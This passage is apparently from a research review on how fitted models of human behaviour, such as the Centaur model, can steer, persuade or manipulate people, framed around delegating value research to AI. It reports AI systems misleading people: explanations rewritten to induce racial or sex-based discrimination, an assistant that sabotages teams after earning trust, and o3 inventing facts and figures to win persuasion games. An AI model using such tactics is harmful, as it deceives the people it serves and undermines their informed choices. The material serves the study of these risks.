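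Dezfouli and colleagues used this one learner model to train two adversaries. The greedy adversary was rewarded in each round with the amount it kept, which was three times the investment minus the repayment. The fair adversary was rewarded only at the end of the game, and its reward was higher when the gap between the two players' total earnings was smaller. Against real investors, the greedy adversary earned significantly more than either the fair one or the random trustee, and the fair adversary left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than they had in simulation.

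The greedy adversary repaid well at first, cut its repayments sharply once investors trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. More surprisingly, the fair adversary also made large early repayments to get people to send more. It needed them to do so because an investor who sends *x* units keeps 20 − *x*, while the trustee receives 3*x*. If *x* is less than 5, the investor is ahead before any repayment, and repaying anything widens the gap. Later, the fair adversary's repayments became roughly proportional to what people sent.

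An investor who had seen only the opening rounds might not have been able to tell which of the two they were playing. Garrabrant had the same worry about overseers who look inside a system and find a model of themselves. The switch from fairness to greed required a new scoring rule and some more computing, but no new information about people. (Li and Yin have since used one model of behaviour for opposite ends with people who take advice from an AI.)

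### How much of the work the model did

To test whether the adversary had found tricks that work on any learner, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a learner model fitted to 1,000 simulated Q-learners, then swapped the two adversaries. The table shows the share of clicks that went to the target in simulations of the two-square task.

| Adversary trained on | Played against model of Q-learners | Played against model of people |
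|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against the model of Q-learners, the adversary with the wrong training gained 5.2 points over the 50% baseline, and the one with the right training gained 23.8. Against the model of people, the gains were 8.1 and 26.4 points. General tricks therefore account for roughly a fifth to a third of the effect, and the rest depends on knowing how the particular kind of learner responds.

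The comparison makes the fitted model look somewhat better than it is. Each well-matched adversary played against the same network it had trained on, so some of its success probably came from quirks of the network that real learners don't share. With people, the gain was 20 points rather than 26.4, though Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the two groups of people may also have differed. They did not try the Q-learning adversary on people, which would have been a more convincing test.

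Dan and Loewenstein had found much the same a year earlier. They compared schedules, which are plans for when each square pays out, on a simulated Q-learner. The Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time under a common-sense schedule that put all the target's rewards first and the other square's last. It chose the target 64% of the time under a schedule optimised for a Q-learner, or 70% if the schedule could also react to each choice. Schedules optimised for a different model of learning, called CATIE, did worse than the common-sense one, with the Q-learner choosing the target 53% of the time under a fixed schedule and 52% under a reactive one.

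They then invited other researchers to compete at steering real people, using either mathematical models or psychological intuition, and tested the entries on more than 3,000 participants. They and Ori Plonsky concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that models had worked best. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several habits people show when choosing, including following trends and repeating their last choice. That schedule beat those based on Q-learning and on intuition.

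That conclusion concerns schedules fixed in advance. Among all the entries, including those that could react to each click, the best was RaCaS, a rule that used no fitted model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that the 262 participants tested with RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues got practically the same result, 70%, from their network, although the two methods were not tested in the same experiment.

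RaCaS is based on a hunch that people like patterns. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by its designers, traces the idea to colleagues who kept saying, while testing earlier schedules, that they had worked out the logic. RaCaS therefore has a pattern that participants can work out, in which the target rewards every second click, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If someone tries the other square, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The other square's rewards mostly come when the target would also have given one, or at the very end. Sticking closely to one square left participants with fewer rewards, an average of 24.6 compared with 28 for those who divided their clicks fairly evenly.

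Even with a fixed schedule, the RaCaS team's intuitive entry got about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks the danger comes from the fitted model. A system barred from modelling people in detail could still apply a rule as simple as "people like patterns". The fitted model replaces the psychologist who would otherwise have to devise each strategy. RaCaS took two people with a good idea and many trial runs, and it works for one task. Dezfouli and colleagues used a single procedure to get steering strategies for three tasks, without needing a theory of why any of them would work.

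### Where the predictions weaken

Few situations in life resemble the two-squares task. The participant has one source of information, the adversary controls all of it, and there is nobody to ask for advice. Each click is worth only a cent, so participants have little reason to be suspicious. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare their effect with a review of nudges in general. RaCaS moved people by 1.16 standard deviations, while the review's average was 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. Most of that difference probably reflects how much of the participant's environment the program controlled, though the review also covered very different kinds of choice.

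Another weakness is that a learner model is accurate, at best, about the kinds of situation in its training data, and an adversary creates new ones. The 484 people had played under reward schedules that did not depend on their choices, so the training data had few cases like a square that stops giving rewards just when someone becomes curious about it. The network's predictions for such cases are partly guesswork. Worse, the adversary searches for situations in which the simulated person makes the choices it is rewarded for, so it will exploit errors in the model that help it as readily as real human weaknesses.

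Statisticians call this covariate shift. Dezfouli and colleagues limited it by keeping their networks small. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the results to the data, retraining the learner model and repeating the process. They conjecture that the steering would usually converge on the desired behaviour. Each round requires more testing on people, which is easier for a company that already has millions of users than for a laboratory that has to recruit and pay participants.

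A method's ability to predict behaviour can therefore differ from its ability to steer it. RaCaS steered people without a numerical forecast of what any of them would do, and a model that forecasts ordinary behaviour very well can still predict poorly how people will respond when someone is trying to influence them. For this reason, Dan and Loewenstein proposed using control as a test of psychological models. A model that lets you change behaviour has probably captured something that a good statistical fit can miss.

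### Centaur, a general predictor

Dezfouli and colleagues needed a new network and new data for each task. One of them, Peter Dayan, later joined a much larger team that tried to build one model for nearly all such tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced that model, Centaur, which predicts what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words.

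The researchers began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and a dataset they call Psych-101, which contains over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote each participant's session as a text transcript of instructions, choices and outcomes, then trained the model to predict only the participant's responses. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

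Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data. Averaged over all responses, the negative log-likelihood, the same measure of error as *L* above, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It did better than the specialised models in every experiment but one.

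Centaur also handled some changes that a network fitted to one task could not. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships searching other planets for treasure. When another study had people play the same game with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted their choices better than a specialised model did (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better). The gap was larger (0.42 against 0.98) on a game with three options, although its training had included games with two options and with more than three, but not with three. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic puzzles better than Llama did, even though Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept that subject out of the training data.

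Centaur has already helped to improve a theory of how people choose. In one experiment, people picked one of two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest how people did it. It proposed that they count the favourable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. In all the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, people had taken the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team then found that a formula simple enough for anybody to read, which combines the number of favourable ratings with the experts' reliability, scored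 71.7, as good as Centaur.

This is a small example of what delegated value research might look like, in which AI systems both propose the explanation and find its faults. The result would also interest a salesperson, because the formula shows how many lukewarm reviews one trusted endorsement can outweigh.

### What the critics of Centaur dispute

Some psychologists deny that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that a system that thinks and one that doesn't would look equivalent to anyone who compared only their outputs.

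Lacking a theory of the mind hardly matters for steering people, since the 2020 networks also lacked one and still worked. It matters a good deal for value research. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a Centaur that predicted choices perfectly would not reveal whether Nora wants her cake, though it could still help the bakery sell it to her.

Another criticism does bear on steering. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice, given all their real choices so far, from generating a whole session from scratch. If a person picks the left option fifty times and then the right option fifty times, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly. But if the rule starts with left and generates each choice from its own previous one, it picks left every time.

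Centaur showed a milder form of this fault. Namazova and colleagues gave it a game in which one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds reversed halfway through. People typically switch after several trials. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than plain Llama did, but when it played by itself it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play looked more human. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting test it had not trained on, in which the sorting rule changes without notice.

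The evidence is less clear on a third game, the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play it unaided and found that it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left. The two teams measured different features of play, so both results may be correct, but an adversary could exploit whichever feature is wrong in a simulated person.

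### Centaur in the adversary's workshop

The 2020 procedure uses its learner model in two ways. When a real person is playing, the model only has to predict their next choice from their earlier ones, which Centaur does well. But during the adversary's training, the model has to simulate whole sessions by itself. If the simulated person never leaves a square that has stopped giving rewards, the adversary will learn that a few early rewards are enough to keep people choosing it, even though real people would switch.

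If later versions overcome this limitation, a general predictor would remove much of the work, such as recruiting 770 people before designing an order of shapes that induces mistakes. The adversary could also test different wordings, because Centaur takes text as input, whereas the 2020 networks took only clicks and rewards. That would extend the method to conversation, where language models have since proved persuasive in large trials.

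It could also start with some knowledge of its target. Binz and colleagues noted that Psych-101 lacked information about individuals. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes how researchers can add age, nationality or psychiatric questionnaire scores to simulate, for instance, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task. The 2020 adversary had to adapt to each person from their choices as they played. One trained on simulated people with a matching profile could be well adapted from the first click, if the profiles are accurate.

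Training an adversary on choices simulated by Centaur would be computationally feasible. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. Fifty experiments, each with 25 participants making about 96 choices, produced about 120,000 choices in total, and the run took roughly 24 hours of processor time. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their two-square adversaries for up to 900,000 steps. At the same speed and one simulated choice per step, that would take about 180 hours, or a little over a week, on one processor.

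The same paper reports that theories built on simulated people can carry over to real ones, which it checked against ten held-out human experiments. This is encouraging for delegation, and equally for anyone who wants to train an adversary. But the simulated participants saw pairs of options in a preset order. The experiments did not test how Centaur responds to an opponent that changes the rewards during play, where Namazova and colleagues would expect problems.

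Binz and colleagues themselves suggest using Centaur to find which experimental designs produce the largest effects, so that psychologists can avoid wasting participants' time. An adversary faces the same formal problem when searching through everything they could show people for whatever influences them most.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) took a step in this direction with real people, using a model learned from data, though not Centaur. Teams worked with an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to harm their results for fifteen. It planned its attacks with the learned model for 13 teams and with a hand-built cognitive model for 12. Both groups scored lower than projected from their first ten rounds, but only the attack with the learned model had a statistically significant effect, and it did significantly more damage than the other. The sample is small, but the study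 compared better and worse models on people, which the 2020 swap of adversaries did not, and its result was in the same direction.

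## One model of behaviour used both to help and to mislead

An AI that advises people usually leaves the decision to them. A bank's software might recommend refusing a loan and show the loan officer which facts about the applicant counted most. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a small network to predict how people respond to such explanations, then used it to rewrite them. They designed one set to make people's decisions more accurate and another to make people discriminate by race, sex or politics. Dezfouli and colleagues had earlier used a single model of investors to train both a greedy and a fair player, but only for a game.

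### Fitting an explanation to a target

Each participant did one of four tasks. They judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a short text was biased, or whether a short text was toxic. An AI advised them on every case. It was right 62% of the time about reoffending and 76% to 86% of the time in the other tasks.

The advice came with a score for each feature of the case, such as the defendant's age or a word in the text. A positive score counts towards one answer and a negative score towards the other. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these scores for a given AI.

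Li and Yin first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people. They hid or exaggerated some of the scores at random so the data would include reactions to unusual explanations, which partly guards against covariate shift. They then trained the network to predict each decision from the case, the advice and the scores. It correctly predicted about 65% to 79% of the decisions it had not trained on, which is modest given that random guessing would get 50%.

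To rewrite an explanation, the experimenters choose a target decision *t* and search for the scores *e* that

minimise −log *H*(*t* | *x*, *m*, *e*), provided that the sum of the scores has the same sign as *m*

where *x* is the case, *m* is the AI's advice (+1 or −1) and *H* is the network's probability that a person will decide *t*. In words, the program changes the explanation until the network predicts the target decision, while the explanation still supports the AI's advice. It starts with random scores and takes up to 100 small steps, each of which should make the target more likely. It does this five times and averages the results. The program needs no access to the AI whose advice it is supposedly explaining.

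### The same search with two targets

An example with invented numbers shows how little has to change. Suppose the AI correctly advises that a certain woman earns more than $50,000, and the explanation scores only her education and her working hours. The network has learned that people agree with this advice with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 3 × education score + 1 × hours score

so the score for education influences them three times as much. To keep the search simple, let the two scores always add up to 0.1, slightly in favour of the advice, and let neither go beyond 0.5 in either direction. A helper wants people to answer "above $50,000", because that is correct. Someone who wants women to look poorer sets the target to "below".

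| Target | Education score | Hours score | Total | Predicted to answer "above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary explanation) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 55% |
| "Above" (helpful) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 75% |
| "Below" (harmful) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 33% |

The harmful explanation puts a strong objection where people are most likely to notice it and makes up the total where they pay less attention. All three explanations would pass a check that they support the advice.

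### What happened to people's decisions

New participants then saw either ordinary or rewritten explanations. Within each task, everyone received the same AI advice on a given case. Li and Yin measured discrimination by comparing error rates between groups. A false positive is a wrong "yes", such as predicting that a defendant will reoffend when they do not, and a false negative is a wrong "no". The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the rewriting had no effect.

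| Task | People whose decisions trained the network | Network's accuracy | Harmful target | Harmful result | Accuracy with helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Men earn over $50,000, women don't | Wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.05) | Higher |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Black defendants reoffend, white ones don't | Wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.05) | Higher |
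| Bias | 72 | 65% | Democratic texts are biased, Republican ones aren't | Wider gap in false negatives (*p* < 0.01) | Higher |
| Toxicity | 42 | 76% | Texts against white people are toxic, those against Black people aren't | Wider gap in false positives (*p* < 0.1) | No significant change |

The harmful explanations worked only partly. Each task had two measures of discrimination, and only one of them changed clearly. The toxicity result would not usually count as significant. The helpful explanations made no significant difference in that task either, perhaps because people were already right more than 80% of the time.

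The helpful version took more work than the harmful one. The experimenters could set the harmful target directly from the defendant's race or the earner's sex. The helpful target had to be right more often than the AI, so they combined the AI's advice with a prediction of what people would decide on their own, which meant recruiting 40 more people per task. Even then, the target was right in only 61% of the reoffending cases set aside for the experiment, compared with 58% for the AI alone.

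The experiment did not test explanations altered without a model of people, for example by exaggerating the score for race, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the model. The participants were crowdworkers who earned $1.20 for six or seven minutes' work, with a $1 bonus for those who got more than 85% right, and their answers had no consequences for any defendant. A judge might give the scores more or less attention. A list of scores also offers fewer ways to influence someone than a conversation does.

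### Why nobody raised the alarm

After the task, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six measures, including usefulness, trust and how well they revealed the AI's decision-making. Ratings of the rewritten explanations rarely differed significantly from those of ordinary ones. Li and Yin found the clearest exception in the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI more with LIME explanations than with the harmful ones (*p* < 0.01). People were also better at this task than at the others, so knowing the subject may offer some protection.

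The most informative ratings are for how well the explanations revealed the AI's decision-making. Participants rated the rewritten scores about as revealing as the real ones, even though the program had produced them without any input from the AI, so they could reveal its reasoning only by luck. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two, and the survey didn't ask whether anything seemed suspicious.

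People do react when the advice itself is bad. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 people identify birds with an AI's help and made the AI fail on some pictures. Participants later relied on it less if it had failed on birds they were likely to feel sure about than if it had failed on random ones. Fan, Zhang and Yuan argue in *Position* (2025) that such attacks limit themselves, because people stop listening to an AI that is visibly wrong. Rewriting only the explanation avoids this problem, since the advice stays as accurate as before.

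Written explanations can also hide errors. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people answers with explanations by a language model. People who judged by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 out of 7). Those who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

### Where help and harm parted

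Both versions used the same network, which held knowledge of how people respond to scores. The target determined whether that knowledge helped people or misled them. Removing the knowledge would have prevented the helpful explanations as well as the harmful ones, so the two could not be separated that way. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that understanding people is close to manipulating them.

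However, the network learned only to predict participants' decisions and had no model of what they wanted. The experiment is therefore evidence against delegating value research only to the extent that such research would produce the same kind of predictor. It probably would if it has to model people's errors.

The target here was a separate setting that somebody had to write down, so anyone with access to the program could read it and see which version was running. Garrabrant's fear that overseers couldn't tell helpers from manipulators applies better to a large trained network, whose objective may not be written anywhere that people can read.

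An overseer who saw only the explanations would have a harder time. One could check how closely the total of the scores tracks the AI's advice. In the reoffending task, Li and Yin found a correlation of 0.97 for SHAP but 0.40 for LIME, and the harmful explanations had 0.38. By this test they were barely worse than a respectable method. (The figures also show that the rule about supporting the advice held only loosely in practice.)

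Comparing decisions across groups works better, and the experimenters themselves detected the discrimination this way. But it requires knowing the right answers, and researchers studying values seldom know them.

### From scores to sentences

Two later projects used similar models to choose or write explanations in words. Both were meant to help, and neither included a harmful version.

For *From Text to Trust* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short comment on how each feature might have contributed to the AI's advice about income or reoffending. Showing people all the comments, or random ones, did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then trained a model on how people had responded and let it choose which comments to show, in what order and when to stop. People who saw these selections were significantly more accurate than people who saw the comments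 in order of each feature's importance to the AI. The earlier experiment lacked this comparison. The result suggests that a model of people adds something beyond what a model of the AI provides.

The program got its results by choosing comments that mostly favoured one side. When it was set to make people follow the advice, 64% of the comments it chose on income and 69% of those on reoffending supported that advice. When it was set to make them reject it, the figures were 11% and 15%. To support a prediction of high income, one of the comments it chose most often was that the person was male. Each comment might be reasonable, but the selection was unbalanced, which fits Noggle's point that accurate information can manipulate through what it leaves out. Li and colleagues warn that someone could easily set a different target and push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

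Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write hints for people judging whether Reddit-style posts were written by a person or an AI. They fitted a simulator to 21,263 decisions by volunteers who had been given hints, then rewarded the language model for hints that would lead the simulated reader to the right answer. In a test with 693 people, readers of the trained model's hints were right 63.7% of the time. The best alternative used the same method with decisions invented by a language model and reached 55.1%, so the data from real people evidently mattered.

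Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin for steering people to a chosen response without improving their understanding of the task. The criticism is fair, but their own method also rewards hints that lead people to a chosen response, in this case the correct one. Reversing the labels would make it reward misleading hints, with no new data about people. The higher accuracy doesn't prove better understanding either, because readers had the hints in front of them. A hint's wording could also give the answer away. For example, "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests that a machine wrote the text, while "informal emotive language" suggests a person did, even when both describe the same phrase.

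### Was the helpful version manipulation?

Participants who saw helpful explanations made better decisions in three tasks, but they did not know anyone was steering them until the researchers told them afterwards.

On Noggle's account, manipulation induces a mistake. The helpful explanations did this by giving people a false idea of why the AI had given its advice, even when the resulting decision was right. A cafeteria manager who quietly puts fruit at eye level also influences people's choices, but without misrepresenting what is on offer. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues is harder to apply, because it also requires that the influence be likely to degrade decision-making, and accuracy went up. However, someone with a false idea of the AI's reasons is less able to notice when those reasons are bad, so the decision-making process suffered even where the result improved.

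Li and colleagues defend explanations that don't match the AI's actual reasoning. They argue that established methods often disagree about why an AI decided as it did, so there may be no single true account to be faithful to. They add that if the aim is a better decision, the AI's exact reasons may not matter, provided that the information leaves people better informed. This defence is reasonable for their own comments, since they told participants that a language model had written them. It is much weaker for the rewritten scores, which people took for the AI's own reasons, because established methods at least examine the AI, even when they disagree.

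The program could also have helped people honestly by showing them the answer it had selected as best, since it made that selection before rewriting anything. Secret steering was unnecessary for people who would have followed an open recommendation, and for those who would have rejected it, the steering overrode a choice that was theirs to make. People had good reason to want the chance to reject the selected answer, because it was wrong in about four out of ten reoffending cases.

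One way to distinguish helping from misleading is to ask whether an explanation would still be useful to someone who knew how it had been chosen. A hint to look for balanced contrasts would still be useful, because readers can go back to the post and judge for themselves. But if people knew that a program had picked a rewritten score to lead them to a certain answer, they could learn nothing from it except what that answer was.

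## Persuasion without a model of the other person's mind

Li and Yin recorded about 4,000 decisions before they tried to steer anyone. In conversation, a persuader usually has to learn about the other person by asking what they know and want. Some psychologists call this planning theory of mind, because it uses an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for this ability. The model did very badly, yet it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did.

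### A game of telling and holding back

In the game MindGames, a persuader chats with a target who has to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy or on whether a school should stop serving meat. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of them at the start.

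The researchers built the games so that telling the target everything would fail. The example below completes one of their examples. The target likes AI safety, fast development and public trust in AI, and scores each proposal +1 for each of these it raises and −1 for each it lowers.

| Proposal | What the target knows | What the target doesn't know | Score at the start | Score after the two right facts | Score with all the facts |
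|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the persuader's choice) | No effect on safety or trust | Raises speed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect on safety | Raises speed and trust | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Raises trust, no effect on speed | Lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by mentioning that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, and by not mentioning B. The same message would fail with a target who disliked speed. In half the games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and one message is enough to win. In the other half, this information is hidden and the persuader has to ask for it.

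Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two win the game and two others spoil it, so a persuader who mentions *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the second is the chance of then hitting both winning ones. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, with six facts.

### Three kinds of target

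In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the best score, given what it had been told, so rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and kept its earlier choice if two proposals tied.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had already tested this version with 124 people and o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. When the facts were revealed, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the facts were hidden, people won 29%, while o1-preview's win rate was 11 points lower and not reliably better than chance. The 2026 study compared o3 with the same human results, then replaced the bot with people. The table shows how often the persuader won.

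| Target | Persuader | Facts hidden | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when the facts were hidden. It asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, and revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5. In one game that Moore and colleagues reproduce, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the bot was set to dislike. It didn't ask about the bot's values until its fourth message, and later made up numbers to argue that its proposal was still better.

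In the second experiment, people played the bot's role. They were assigned values and earned a $1 bonus whenever they made the best choice by those values. When the facts were hidden, o3 now won about half its games, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was significant only when the facts were revealed.

Targets in the third experiment judged the proposals by their own values, which a survey had recorded beforehand, so a persuader could also win by changing what they cared about. o3's 94% win rate with revealed facts comes from only 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers had excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit their survey answers, which removed 65 of o3's 83 games in that condition. When they included such games, revealing the facts no longer made a significant difference to o3's success, but its lead over human persuaders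 became significant with hidden facts as well as revealed ones. The experiment recorded only which proposal people chose at the end of the chat, so it doesn't show whether any change of mind lasted.

### Why people were easier to persuade

Moore and colleagues also worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a person. With assigned values and hidden facts, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won 2% of their games against it. In the third experiment, o3 won 66% of its games overall and would have won 12% against the bot. Human persuaders won 45% and would have won 4% against the bot. Most of the persuasion therefore didn't depend on choosing the right facts.

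Part of the explanation is harmless. People could break a tie in the persuader's favour, but the bot never did. Some games also contained a proposal that suited both sides better than the target's first choice. In the second experiment, 61% of people's choices matched the bot's, another 20% were different but equally good by the assigned values, 19% were better, and almost none were worse. People also volunteered what they wanted, so the persuader didn't have to ask. But that can't be the full explanation, because a persuader who used such hints to pick the right facts would have convinced the bot too.

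Much of the remaining persuasion probably came from rhetoric, some of it made up. MindGames gives persuaders only the direction of each effect, for instance that a proposal helps marine ecosystems. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 invented floating turbines that act as artificial reefs and a fund that would spend 2% of revenue on kelp beds and coral, and the target chose o3's proposal. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, misrepresenting information this way can be manipulative even if nothing in the message is tailored to the listener.

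Moore and colleagues suspect that the volume of information also helped, since o3 mentioned about twice as many facts as human persuaders. Their own statistical check gives this little support, because the number of facts made no significant difference in either experiment with human targets, and longer messages were associated with less success in the second. Much larger trials give better evidence on information and personalisation.

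### Knowing a mind and changing it

MindGames separates the ability to persuade people from the ability to model them, whereas the argument against delegation treats a good model of people as the means to manipulate them. When what a target knew and valued was hidden, o3 was much worse than people at discovering it but no worse at changing a person's choice. Human persuaders also changed people's choices without much investigation, asking them fewer than two questions per game.

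If generic rhetoric already persuades people, the extra knowledge gained from value research may add less to the danger than the argument assumes, which is partly reassuring about delegation. But it would also mean that keeping a chatbot ignorant of its users is not enough to make it harmless.

But o3 learned a lot about people in general from human writing, even though it failed to model the particular person it was talking to. The experiments therefore don't test the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, which would presumably also lack o3's rhetorical skill.

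Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 understands minds by association, matching situations to strategies that tend to succeed, while people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause a choice. They concede that weak planning, poor use of memory or the bot's uncooperative manner could have produced the same scores.

### A failure to ask

The 2025 study contains good evidence that o1-preview struggled because it didn't ask questions. When the researchers showed it an example of a winning game, its success rate with hidden facts rose from about 20% to 60%. When they made it choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of the time, about as often as when the facts were revealed. Hinting that it might want to ask questions didn't help. Each variant covered only 20 games, but the results suggest that o1-preview could use the answers well once something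 made it ask for them. Weaker models also asked more in these variants but won no more often, so a model must also be able to reason from the answers.

Newer models show a similar weakness in problems that have nothing to do with minds. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed facts from problems in fields such as logic and medicine, and let models including GPT-5 ask for them. In the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking too soon. Yet they solved the logic problems when they were given the missing facts, much as o3 usually beat the bot when it could see the bot's values. This looks more like a general weakness in gathering information than one specific to understanding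 other minds.

The fault also appears when the missing information is about a person's preferences. In a simulated shopping task described in *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were only requests to confirm something the user had already made clear.

Models have become better at planning around other people's beliefs since o3 (April 2025). In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For example, a model might have to make one character wrongly believe that another is still in the break room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that required a false belief, and was the only model to outperform the human participants.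 Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in just under half. But the characters go wherever the model sends them and have no wishes for it to discover, so these tasks are closer to MindGames with the facts revealed. The results show that a newer model can plan what others will believe, but not whether it would ask the right questions first.

### Giving the persuader the facts

If o3 mainly lacked facts about its target, a system that had them should be more persuasive. Against the bot, the gain was large, from 6% to 65%. The gain with human targets is much less certain, because the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant and the rise from 43% to 94% depended on which games the researchers counted. Facts about a target are also much easier to use in MindGames than in an ordinary argument about politics, because simple arithmetic in the game shows which ones to mention.

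Training can help a model use information about its opponent's views. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small model to persuade other language models, and gave it running estimates of how far its opponent agreed with various counterarguments. It shifted opinions by an average of 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.6 for a model trained without the estimates. Models without this training gained little from the same information. GPT-4o, for example, went from 10.2 to 11.7 against one of the opponents. The benefit of the estimates also depended on the opponent. Against Llama 3.1, which was not used in training, the model trained with the estimates did slightly worse than the one trained without them.

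A persuader can also learn to persuade a target whose psychology is hidden from it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, gave each simulated target a private reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure or a belief tied to their identity. After every exchange, the researchers measured whether the target felt understood and was becoming more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any improvement. Their small trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best of five models without this training, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Persuaders rewarded without these measurements reached at most 35.8%, so feedback on the target's state of mind evidently helped.

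Knowing the individual may matter most when people have personal reasons for their views. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of two people who find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because they had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would address only the first complaint. Against simulated targets with personal histories like these, the language model DeepSeek succeeded 20% of the time by arguing directly and 37% of the time when it tracked the target's changing stance. On three older benchmarks, which tie their targets' views less closely to experience, direct argument succeeded between 78% and 99% of the time, although each benchmark had its own rules for success.

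The targets in all three studies were language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people. Still, the results fit Moore and colleagues' prediction that tailored arguments will matter more with people who think carefully about what they hear. If the prediction is right, rhetoric like o3's would work best on people who aren't paying much attention, and a persuader would need to know more about other people to persuade them.

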